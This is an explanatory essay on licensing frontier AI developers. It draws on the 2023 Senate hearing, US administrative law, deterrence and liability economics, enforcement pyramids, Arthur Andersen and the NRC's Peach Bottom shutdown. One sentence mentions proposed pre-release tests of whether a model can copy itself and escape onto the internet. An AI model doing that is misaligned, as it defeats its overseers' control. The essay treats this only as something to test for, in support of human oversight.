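# Revocable licences as a means of enforcing limits on advanced AI development

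## What a licence is, and how it differs from a ban, a fine and a lawsuit

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It usually comes with conditions, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it. Governments license nuclear reactors, aircraft designs, medicines and explosives dealers. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

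The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released its model GPT-4 two months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry. Senator Lindsey Graham drew an analogy with nuclear power. He said that nuclear weapons still threatened humanity but that reactors might help with climate change, and that nobody could build a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For AI, he wanted an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away". He asked whether companies would have a reason to do things right if they could "actually be taken out of business". Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do", according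 to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

In his opening statement, published the same day in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman tentatively suggested that the government "might consider" some mix of licensing and testing. When Senator John Kennedy pressed for specifics, he proposed creating an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capability, writing tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and bringing in outside auditors. He thought the easiest threshold for requiring a licence would be an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), but he preferred one based on particular capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He thought the models of 2023 did not need a licence and intended the scheme for later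 ones.

O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, reported that IBM's Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, and that she opposed a dedicated AI regulator in her prepared remarks. When Graham questioned her, she conceded that a licence might suit "some of them, potentially".

### The parts of a licence regime

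Graham spoke of issuing a licence and taking it away. For either to matter, four things have to be in place.

- A general prohibition. The law professors Biber and Ruhl (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, describe the usual arrangement: a legislature forbids an activity by statute and leaves an agency to authorise it on terms. Without the prohibition, a company that loses its licence loses a piece of paper and carries on.
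- Criteria for granting. Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as his model. The developer would make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and explain why the benefits exceed the harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would check it.
- Continuing conditions. These are duties the holder must keep meeting, such as reporting incidents or admitting inspectors. A licence with no conditions is an entrance exam.
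- A power to vary, suspend or revoke. A regulator can tighten a condition. It can suspend the licence, for a time or until the holder corrects a fault, or revoke it for good, after which the holder must stop or apply again.

The prohibition also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If an activity is lawful by default, a regulator who suspects danger must find the evidence and make the case against it while the activity continues. Under a licence, the applicant must make the case for the activity before starting it. This is important for frontier AI because companies know far more about their products than the government does.

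Licensing also gives officials a lot of discretion. Richard Epstein, a law professor, attacked the permit power in the 1990s as an enormous power in the state, and a review in the online law journal Jotwell recalls that he called it a "racket". The power is widely used in the United States, where dozens of federal agencies issue tens of thousands of permits a year, according to *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States.

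Biber and Ruhl distinguish two kinds of permit. For a specific permit, an agency studies one applicant's plans at length and writes terms to fit. For a general permit, it describes a category of activity in advance and lets anyone who fits go ahead. General permits leave less room for favouritism and cost much less to run, and Biber and Ruhl think they ease many of Epstein's worries. An AI regime could use both, with a general permit for modest models and individual scrutiny for the few at the frontier. Altman proposed something similar when he asked the senators to spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects.

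### Company, product, activity or facility

A licence has to cover a particular activity or product. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI in the United States, discusses "approval regulation", its term for rules that require an authority's approval before an activity or product can go ahead. It draws on the examples of three agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate and, separately, the manufacture of copies with a production certificate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug in stages, from laboratory research through clinical trials and review to monitoring on the market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls both the construction and the operation of a reactor.

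The FAA's type certificate covers a product, and a reactor's operating licence covers a facility. For AI, a product licence would cover one model, and a facility licence might cover a data centre. A licence could also cover an activity, such as a single training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how this could be introduced gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each, and perhaps eventually need approval for particular runs, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. Graham's threat to put a firm out of business implies a licence for the company itself.

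What a licence covers determines how much a regulator can take away, and when. A developer that loses the licence for one model can go on selling its others. A developer that loses its company licence has to stop everything, including harmless services, so a regulator may be reluctant to revoke it. Approval of training runs comes earliest, before a dangerous model exists, but the regulator also has the least evidence then, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Product licences for AI have a weakness that aircraft certificates lack. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are software, and as Mark and Scher point out, people can copy and distribute them freely. If a developer has already published the weights, revoking its licence won't stop other people from running copies.

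### Registration, certificates, fines and lawsuits

Several other tools look like licences, and the differences mostly come down to timing and to who may say no.

Under a registration scheme, a company tells the authority who it is and what it is doing, and officials have no power to refuse. Notifying the government of a training run is a form of registration. Certification is a statement by some person or body that a thing meets a standard. A certificate amounts to a licence when the law forbids the activity without it. A firm may sell software without a voluntary security badge, but an airline may not fly passengers in an aircraft whose design the FAA has never approved.

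A company fined for a breach can pay and continue the activity, so a rich company can treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Suspending or revoking its licence stops the activity and cuts off the income that would have paid the fine. Even so, the threat of losing a licence can fail to deter a breach.

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued strongly for liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. He had a point, since lawsuits need no new agency and don't depend on a single official whom a company can win over. Marcus replied that the plan would make many lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. He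 also thought the law had gaps, for example in dealing with billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of being sued would deter companies, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion.

The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company before any harm occurs, so Marcus's complaint about delay only partly applies. But the threat works only if victims can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay, and both are doubtful for the catastrophes that most worry supporters of licensing. Marcus wanted to keep lawsuits "among the tools", and a legislature can make licence holders liable as well.

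A developer can also submit to outside supervision by contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes contracts as a start, but notes that a developer that would lose years of work to a supervisor's veto can leave the contract, reorganise itself, or carry on in a country that the contract does not reach. It concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

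A ban is a prohibition with no route to permission, or none before a certain date. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked the witnesses whether they would join it. Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause", asking whether another six months would follow the first, and wanted standards that a model has to meet. Marcus had signed the letter, but said the focus should be a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases. His proposal amounts to a licence rule, since it forbids release and says what would lift the prohibition. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that rivals abroad would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker said that there would be no pause because no body existed to enforce one. Booker's objection applied equally to licensing, which most of the room preferred,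 because no body existed to issue AI licences either.

### What American law requires before a licence goes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the general rules for US federal agencies, defines "license" broadly. The definition, now in section 551 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, includes permits, certificates, registrations, charters and any "other form of permission". The distinction between registration and licensing is useful for thinking about policy, but it therefore makes little difference to the procedure.

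The statutory definition of "sanction" includes fines and the "requirement, revocation, or suspension of a license". Requiring someone to get a licence is therefore a sanction in law, just as revoking one is, although in everyday use the word means a penalty for breaking a rule. Under section 558(b) of the U.S. Code, an agency may impose a sanction only within the jurisdiction delegated to it and as the law authorises, so it cannot require AI developers to hold licences without that legal authority.

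Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion by considering how courts would review approval regulation. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, judges look for clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of great economic or political weight. Private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024 alone, so they have no doubt that approval regulation would qualify, and they find no existing agency with the power to impose it. Even under a new statute, the agency's criteria could not be "arbitrary" or "capricious", so it would have to support each one with evidence and apply it consistently. Mark and Scher expect capabilities and safety techniques to change faster than the agency could make rules.

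Under section 558(c), before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must normally give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so and a chance "to demonstrate or achieve compliance". Because the holder can "achieve" compliance, correcting the fault may be enough even if the complaint was right. Agencies repeat this rule in their own regulations. ATF, the federal explosives regulator, gives a licence holder 15 days to respond under its *Opportunity for compliance* regulation, and the NRC has a version in almost the same words as the statute.

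By default, American law gives a licence holder a warning and a second chance after an ordinary lapse. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases in which "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", so an agency facing an urgent danger could probably act without warning first.

Section 558(c) also provides that if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in good time, the licence does not expire until the agency has decided. Delay by the agency therefore keeps newcomers from starting but lets incumbents carry on. Anyone designing a short-term AI licence that ends unless the regulator renews it would have to deal with this rule.

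Congress can remove these protections, but under section 559 a later statute must do so expressly. Congress has done this for exports in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls, which, with two exceptions, exempts the government's functions from section 558 and from the Act's provisions on judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS wrote in 1991 that this made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". A company whose AI model needs an export licence, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026, therefore has much weaker procedural rights than an explosives dealer.

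### Weighing benefit against danger

A licence lets a regulator allow some cases and refuse others, while a ban treats them all alike. A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows when it is worth distinguishing between cases.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it adds 100 units of value to society, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 2,000 units of harm. The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Allowing the technology outright has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, and banning it has an expected value of 0. If those are the only choices, the ban is better, even though the technology is nine times more likely to be safe than dangerous.

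A regulator could instead test each case before granting a licence. In this example, the test stops 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. The expected benefit from safe cases that pass is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, and the expected harm from dangerous cases that pass is 0.1 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 20. Licensing therefore has a net benefit of 81 − 20 = 61, which is better than either alternative.

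If the harm is 10,000, the same test lets through an expected loss of 100, so the licence is worth 81 − 100 = −19 and the ban is better.

| Policy | Expected value if the harm is 2,000 | Expected value if the harm is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow outright | −110 | −910 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Licence with the imperfect test | 61 | −19 |

With the other numbers fixed, the licence is better than the ban if the harm is below 8,100, and better than free permission if the harm is above 100. Below 100, the benefits lost when the regulator wrongly refuses good projects outweigh the harm it prevents. The result also depends on how well the test works. At a harm of 10,000, a test that stops 92% of dangerous cases instead of 90% brings the licence to +1, just ahead of the ban. So two people who agree on how bad an AI catastrophe would be can still disagree about banning the technology, because one trusts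 the tests a little more.

The power to revoke raises the licence's value further. Suppose the regulator keeps monitoring after it grants the licence, spots half of the dangerous cases that passed the test, and withdraws permission before they do any damage. At a harm of 10,000, the expected loss falls from 100 to 50, and the licence is worth 31. This works only if harm builds slowly enough for somebody to notice and step in. *Who Can Say No?* warns that existing oversight mechanisms grew up around risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo, and that frontier AI may not fit that pattern. If the first sign of danger is the disaster itself, revocation adds nothing, and protection depends entirely on the test done before the licence is granted.

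The model leaves out the costs of testing and delay. If together they exceeded 61 in the first example, the ban would again be the better policy. When Senator Peter Welch asked at the hearing about the perils of an agency, the answers were largely about these costs. Altman feared that regulation would slow American industry while China moved ahead, and that it would impose burdens that a company like OpenAI could carry but a smaller one could not. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which the rules keep out "the little players" and otherwise achieve nothing. Altman's company stood to gain from such rules, which is a reason to take that risk seriously and to be somewhat cautious about his enthusiasm for licences.

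The 90% figure is also an assumption, and a regulator needs funding to reach it. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in enforcement, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" unless they had money and scientific expertise. A regulator that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones will refuse some good projects and approve some bad ones. If it approved half of all cases at random, the result in the first example would be −55, which is worse than a ban.

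People also disagree about the chance of danger, and no experiment is likely to settle it soon. With a harm of 2,000 and the original test, the licence is the best of the three policies when that chance is between roughly 0.6% and 31%. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should prefer no licence requirement, and someone who puts it at 50% should prefer a ban. Both views have serious defenders in AI, and a legislature setting up a licence regime has to choose a figure between them, at least implicitly, when it decides how strict the test should be.

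## Why the threat of losing a licence deters, and when it fails

A strict test protects nobody if a company can gain overall from breaking the conditions of its licence. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published 1968), treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. The state can influence that choice through the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment.

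### The company's calculation

For a company with a licence, the punishment has two parts, a fine and the possible loss of the licence. Becker did not split it this way, but his reasoning extends easily. A company that cares only about its expected profit will obey a rule if

p(F + qV) > G

where G is what it would gain by breaking the rule, p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, F is the fine, V is the value of the licence to the company, and q is the chance that the regulator, having detected the breach, really does revoke.

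A hypothetical AI developer could gain $500 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early. The regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. The fine is $1 million, similar to fines in some US state AI laws, and the licence is worth $20 billion.

| What follows if the regulator detects the breach | Expected cost to the company | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|
| The fine alone | $0.2 million | No |
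| The fine and a certain 30-day suspension that costs $1 billion | About $200 million | No |
| The fine and a 5% chance of revocation | About $200 million | No |
| The fine and a 12.5% chance of revocation | About $500 million | Only just |
| The fine and a 50% chance of revocation | About $2 billion | Yes |

The fine alone would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter this company. A suspension would have to last about 75 days, assuming each day costs the same and business then resumes as before. But it may not resume. A permit suspension in California eventually put the robotaxi company Cruise out of business.

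V is the value of the future profits that would go with the licence, which may be much less than the value of the company. It is small if the company can reapply next year or carry on from another country. It is close to zero if the company is about to go bankrupt anyway, so this threat is weakest against desperate firms. But V does grow as the company grows, without anyone amending a statute, while a fine fixed in dollars becomes less of a threat each year. (A legislature can also set fines as a share of revenue, which solves part of the problem.)

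The chance that the regulator detects a breach matters as much as the chance that it then revokes the licence, because the two are multiplied. In the example, their product has to be about 2.5% to deter the company. If the regulator detected only one breach in fifty, the company's expected loss would be $400 million even if detection always led to revocation, and it would still skip the test.

Becker saw that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly, since police and courts are expensive and a heavier sentence may not be. In principle, the deterrent is the same. But he also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that certainty deters more than severity, and early estimates for seven American felonies usually supported this view. In his theory, this means that offenders like taking risks. AI founders who are used to betting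 the whole firm may also disregard a small chance of ruin. If so, a regulator should fund more inspectors before it asks for harsher sanctions.

### Stopping the offender

Revoking a licence can work even when a company has misjudged the consequences of breaking the rules or never considered them, whereas a fine works only by influencing that judgment. In *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, a paper for the OECD, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1993) separates deterrence from incapacitation, which means making an offender unable to do further harm. He writes that a regulator withdraws a nursing home's licence to protect the residents, regardless of whether the owner is greedy, incompetent or simply hates the government. His extreme case is a mine owner who chases a safety inspector off the property with a gun.

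Incapacitation also offers a way out of what the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap. In Braithwaite's example, an illegal manipulation of the stock market brings in $10 million on average, and the authorities can detect and prove it only one time in a hundred. To deter a rational offender, the fine would have to be more than $1 billion. A fine that large might bankrupt the firm, or leave it unable to build plants and pay workers, so the state does not impose it. Braithwaite concludes that the state must instead use measures that stop the conduct, such as jailing executives, obtaining injunctions or threatening the licence.

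A regulator can also revoke a licence before anybody has been hurt, whereas a lawsuit for damages requires a victim. A company that switches off a required alarm breaks a licence condition immediately, even if nothing goes wrong for years. So the p in the formula is the chance that an inspector finds the alarm off, which can be far higher than the chance of a disaster.

Suspension also changes who gains from delay. A company that contests a fine keeps operating during the dispute, so it may want the dispute to last. A suspended company loses money, about $33 million a day in the example, until it satisfies the regulator that it has corrected the fault. A company that did nothing wrong faces the same pressure. American law normally protects against this by giving a licence holder notice and a second chance, but this also means that q is roughly zero for an honest first lapse that the company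 corrects.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Hawley's alternative at the 2023 Senate hearing was to let people sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four things that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue at all, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first favours lawsuits, because developers know more about their models than officials do. The second strongly favours safety rules, because developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

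*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that liability can deter too little when the possible harm is larger than everything the injurer owns. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court can take only $30,000. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

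Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a model with a 6% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a $1 billion safety measure would lower that chance to 5%. The measure would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm, so it is worth its cost to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected losses by only $200 million. Under strict liability, which makes the developer pay for any harm it causes whether or not it was careful, it will skip the measure.

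A negligence rule does better here, as Shavell also showed, because a company that took proper care owes nothing. The developer can spend $1 billion on the measure and be free of liability, or skip it and face an expected loss of 6% of $20 billion, which is $1.2 billion, so it buys the measure. But the court has to know what proper care was, and the incentive disappears for poorer companies. With $10 billion in assets, the developer's expected loss is only $600 million, so it skips the measure.

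Insurance is only a partial solution. A company that cannot pay for the worst case has little reason to buy full cover, because part of the premium would go towards losses it would never have borne. A government can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell found that this works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and price accordingly. If they can't, full cover removes the company's reason to be careful. Insurers may struggle to judge an AI developer's safety practices, at least for now. A government could instead require every company to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this shuts out small firms that would willingly pay for the expected harm but couldn't cover the worst case.

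Shavell thought direct safety rules would help if companies had to follow them as a precondition for the activity, which is how a licence condition works. But he noted that the rules can only be as good as the regulator that writes them, and that a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may do too much of the risky activity. His paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* treats the same problem formally and concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A licence is a convenient way to combine them, since its conditions can require both safety measures and insurance.

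Like a lawsuit, revocation cannot cost a company more than the company is worth, however many people the company has endangered. But a regulator can revoke a licence when it finds a violation, without waiting for a disaster. The developer with $20 billion saves $1 billion by skipping the safety measure. If inspectors have a 20% chance of noticing and the licence is worth all $20 billion, a 25% chance of revocation once they notice is enough to cancel the saving. Strict liability put the same $20 billion at stake but did not cancel the saving, because the company had to pay only after a disaster, which is rare.

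### The enforcement ladder

A regulator whose only sanction is revocation is weaker than it looks. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives the example of putting a television station off the air. The sanction is so drastic that the authority could not use it, politically or morally, for anything but the most extraordinary offence. The station knows this and can ignore the threat, because q is close to zero even though V is enormous.

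His answer is a series of smaller sanctions before revocation. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator forgives it and returns to milder measures. Braithwaite draws these steps as a pyramid because most of the work should happen at the bottom. He and the law professor Ian Ayres developed the idea in a 1992 book, and it is now one of the best known in the study of regulation.

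Part of the case for threatening to revoke a licence comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled the regulator and the company as players who meet repeatedly, each tempted to exploit the other. In such games, tit for tat does well in many circumstances. A player using this strategy cooperates first, retaliates when the other side cheats, and forgives as soon as the cheating stops.

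Braithwaite gives the same advice but starts from a different view of people. He thinks most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, while some obey only when it is profitable. The second kind will exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone, but a regulator that punishes everybody loses the goodwill of the first kind and is constantly in court. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and 75% would obey as long as the 5% faced a credible threat of punishment. His guess was only an administrator's impression, but it shows why a regulator might need the power to revoke licences to deal with a handful of firms, yet hardly ever use it.

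Braithwaite goes further and suggests that the taller the pyramid, the more it pushes companies towards cooperating at the base. His evidence is a classification of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, one group of which had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could close broadcasters but supervised them through what one lawyer called "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite acknowledges that this evidence is weak because the data could not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals. The powers may have gone unused because companies feared them and behaved well, or because the agencies were too timid to use them, in which case companies may have behaved as they liked.

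Later research supports parts of the theory. The blog post *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite as saying that the theory appeals because it reconciles evidence that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires". His website's page on *Responsive regulation* cites a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, as proof that the approach is effective. That review favoured a mixture of interventions over any single one, which is a reason to have several rungs but little evidence on whether revocation needs to be the top one. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, observes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, and suggests that officials like the theory partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want. Its popularity is therefore poor evidence that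 it works.

### Why regulators hesitate

Smaller sanctions help with ordinary breaches, but a stubborn company can still bet that the regulator won't revoke its licence. Becker's essay helps explain why the regulator might back down. A fine costs society very little because it transfers money from the offender to the public, but most other punishments also hurt bystanders. Revocation takes a service away from customers and jobs away from workers, although competitors may pick up some of both. Becker also mentions that juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe. In eighteenth-century England, the law threatened death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out.

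The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the standard warning. In 2001 it was one of five firms that audited nearly all large American companies, with revenue of about $9.3 billion and some 85,000 staff, 28,000 of them in the United States. One of its clients was Enron, an energy trader that paid it $52 million in 2000 and went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. Earlier that year, Andersen had paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The penalty equalled about seven weeks of fees from Enron.

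Employees of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded documents as investigators closed in on Enron. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. The $500,000 fine mattered far less than the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule that convicted felons cannot audit public companies. Andersen agreed to stop auditing them by the end of August and gave up its licences. Clients had been leaving since before the trial, and nearly all the American staff, most of whom had never worked on Enron, lost their jobs or moved to other firms.

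In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. By then there was no firm left to take the licences back, so the government could not reverse the mistake as it could have by refunding a fine.

Andersen's end may have frightened other auditors, but it also left only four large firms. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and changes to its business, and many observers thought that destroying another auditor would have done too much harm. Revoking one licence had made the remaining ones more valuable and the next revocation less likely. A regulator of frontier AI would have a similar problem, because there are only a few leading developers and a growing number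 of hospitals, banks and government departments depend on their models.

A smaller sanction can deter more than a larger one if the regulator is more likely to impose it. The developer in the earlier example stands to gain $500 million from breaking the rule and has a 20% chance of being detected. If the regulator can only revoke a company licence worth $20 billion, and everyone thinks there is a 10% chance it would do so, the expected cost is $400 million and the developer breaks the rule. If the regulator can instead revoke the licence for a single model worth $5 billion, and everyone thinks there is a 60% chance it would, the expected cost is $600 million and the developer obeys.

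Another option, which Braithwaite suggests in an OECD paper, is to threaten to withdraw the licence unless the owners sell the business, as a going concern, to another operator. The owners and managers would lose the business, but customers would keep their service and most workers would keep their jobs. This requires a buyer the regulator trusts. In an industry with few competitors, the most likely buyer may be a rival, and the sale would then leave even fewer companies that the regulator could close without serious disruption.

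### When punishment comes too late

So far the gain from breaking a rule has been smaller than the value of the licence, but in a race for a very valuable technology it might not be. Suppose that skipping a safety evaluation raises a developer's chance of winning a $2 trillion market by five percentage points. That increase is worth $100 billion, so even the certain loss of a $20 billion licence would not outweigh it. And if the runner-up gets nothing, the licence of a company that is falling behind may be worth less than $20 billion.

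This is a little too pessimistic, because a regulator that acts quickly can take away the company's gain as well as its licence. If revocation always comes before the company has collected any of the gain, then, ignoring the fine, the condition for deterrence becomes pq(V + G) > G. With these numbers, the regulator would have to catch and shut down at least five out of six offenders in time, which few regulators in any field manage. The regulator would also have to be able to take the gain away, which it can't do if the company has already published the model's weights.

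The possibility of catastrophe is an even harder problem, because deterrence reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. If ten developers each make one critical safety decision a year, with a 99% chance of following the rules each time, there is about a 10% chance of at least one violation within a year and a 63% chance within ten years. That would be an excellent record for most kinds of misconduct, but a terrible one if a single violation could kill millions of people, since revoking the licence afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

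*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a series of sanctions for AI developers: publicity, fines, and, in "particularly egregious" cases, loss of market access, including revocation of licences. Its example of an egregious case is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage, while ignoring explicit instructions from the regulator.

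A critic on an internet forum objected that a regulator should never let a developer break the rules, because even one violation might kill everyone. The critic wrote that fines, bad publicity, prosecution and exclusion from the market were hopelessly inadequate, and that only oversight of training runs could prevent a violation.

One of the paper's authors, speaking individually, replied that perfect compliance does not exist and that models of the time did not require it. The author said the aim was to set up a normal regulatory process before models became dangerous enough to require it, and to find measures that authors from companies, universities and non-profits could all support. The author conceded that these measures were not ambitious, but pointed out that the paper's section on licensing allowed for an agency to oversee development.

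The critic accepted that perfect compliance is hard, but thought the paper had missed the main benefit of such oversight by presenting it as a way for regulators to learn about the technology. The critic wanted government auditors to check compliance during a training run, with the power to stop the run and revoke the licence immediately.

Anderljung and colleagues disagree with the critic less than it seems, because they themselves wrote that ordinary enforcement "penalizes non-compliance after the fact" and offered licensing as the more preventative option. The critic is right that if a violation might be irreversible, prevention must come mainly from inspection and prior approval at each step, with the fear of punishment only as support. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design modelled on aircraft certification, takes this approach. A developer would need authorisation before training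 any model above a high threshold of training compute. The regulator would monitor the training and set requirements for release during it, and the developer would have to pass experiments testing each requirement before deploying the model.

The author's point about perfect compliance applies to this design too. A developer could train a model in secret, or finish an approved one and use it inside the company without permission. *Certified Safe* lists such unsanctioned deployment among the main challenges for its own scheme.

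Revocation is still useful under such a system because some breaches are very easy to detect. A regulator knows at once if a company turns away its inspectors or fails to file a report. With p close to 1, the developer in the first example would obey even if there were only a 2.5% chance of losing its licence. The threat of revocation is much better at securing access for inspectors than at punishing the violations they would find.

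## Nuclear reactors: permission with conditions, and a plant ordered to close

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least one full-time inspector at every nuclear power plant in the United States, and an owner who obstructs the inspectors can lose permission to operate. Nuclear power therefore shows how a regulator uses a licence when it has good access to the plants. It was also Senator Graham's model for regulating AI.

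### How the NRC controls a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to run a reactor without a licence. The owners of most plants now operating needed two permissions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor, one to build the plant and another to run it. The operating licence contains technical specifications, such as how many emergency diesel generators the plant must have ready and how much fuel oil they need. If a generator breaks down, the owner must repair it within a fixed time, such as three, seven or 30 days, or shut the reactor within hours of the deadline. Lochbaum (2016) describes these limits in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*. He was a specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group that has long criticised the NRC. Because of such limits, owners often shut reactors without any order from the regulator.

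In *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how well inspection worked. No inspector can watch everything, so the NRC's staff check a sample of the work and judge the whole plant from it. Two in five inspectors had told GAO that they did not have enough time to make sure plants were complying.

When inspectors find a breach, the NRC usually starts with a notice of violation, and the owner has to reply with the steps it will take and a date for full compliance. For serious or repeated breaches the NRC can add a fine, which from 1980 could reach $100,000 a day for each violation. Its strongest response is an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence, under section 2.202 of its regulations (eCFR). The NRC rarely issues orders. In the fiscal years 1981 to 1986 it found 12,170 violations and issued 16 enforcement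 orders, only some of which closed a plant.

Other orders change what an owner must do while the plant keeps running. A year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) added duties to every US power reactor licence. An order can also make an owner's promises binding. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* includes one from 2012 that required the owner of the Palisades plant to keep commitments it had made in mediation.

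### Peach Bottom

The best-documented closure is that of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where the Philadelphia Electric Company operated two large reactors, Units 2 and 3. The NRC had plenty of warning. In June 1985 one of its inspectors saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty. The NRC called the company to a conference but let the plant run. A year later it found a complacent attitude to procedures and fined the company for the fourth time over staff errors, and its most senior official wrote to the company's chairman. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives this history.

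On 24 March 1987 someone told the NRC's regional office that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom. The NRC drew up a rota of inspectors to watch the room around the clock, starting three days later (Cowgill, 1987, *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List*). On 31 March it ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours and not to restart Unit 2, which was already down for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) warned other plants that, according to the investigation so far, control-room staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, especially on the night shift, and that managers either knew or should have known. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.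 On another occasion, several operators were playing video games.

The NRC could skip the usual notice and second chance because it found an "immediate threat to the public health and safety", which fell under the exception for urgent danger. The test was whether the NRC still had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, and it had lost that assurance. It did not have to show that any equipment had failed.

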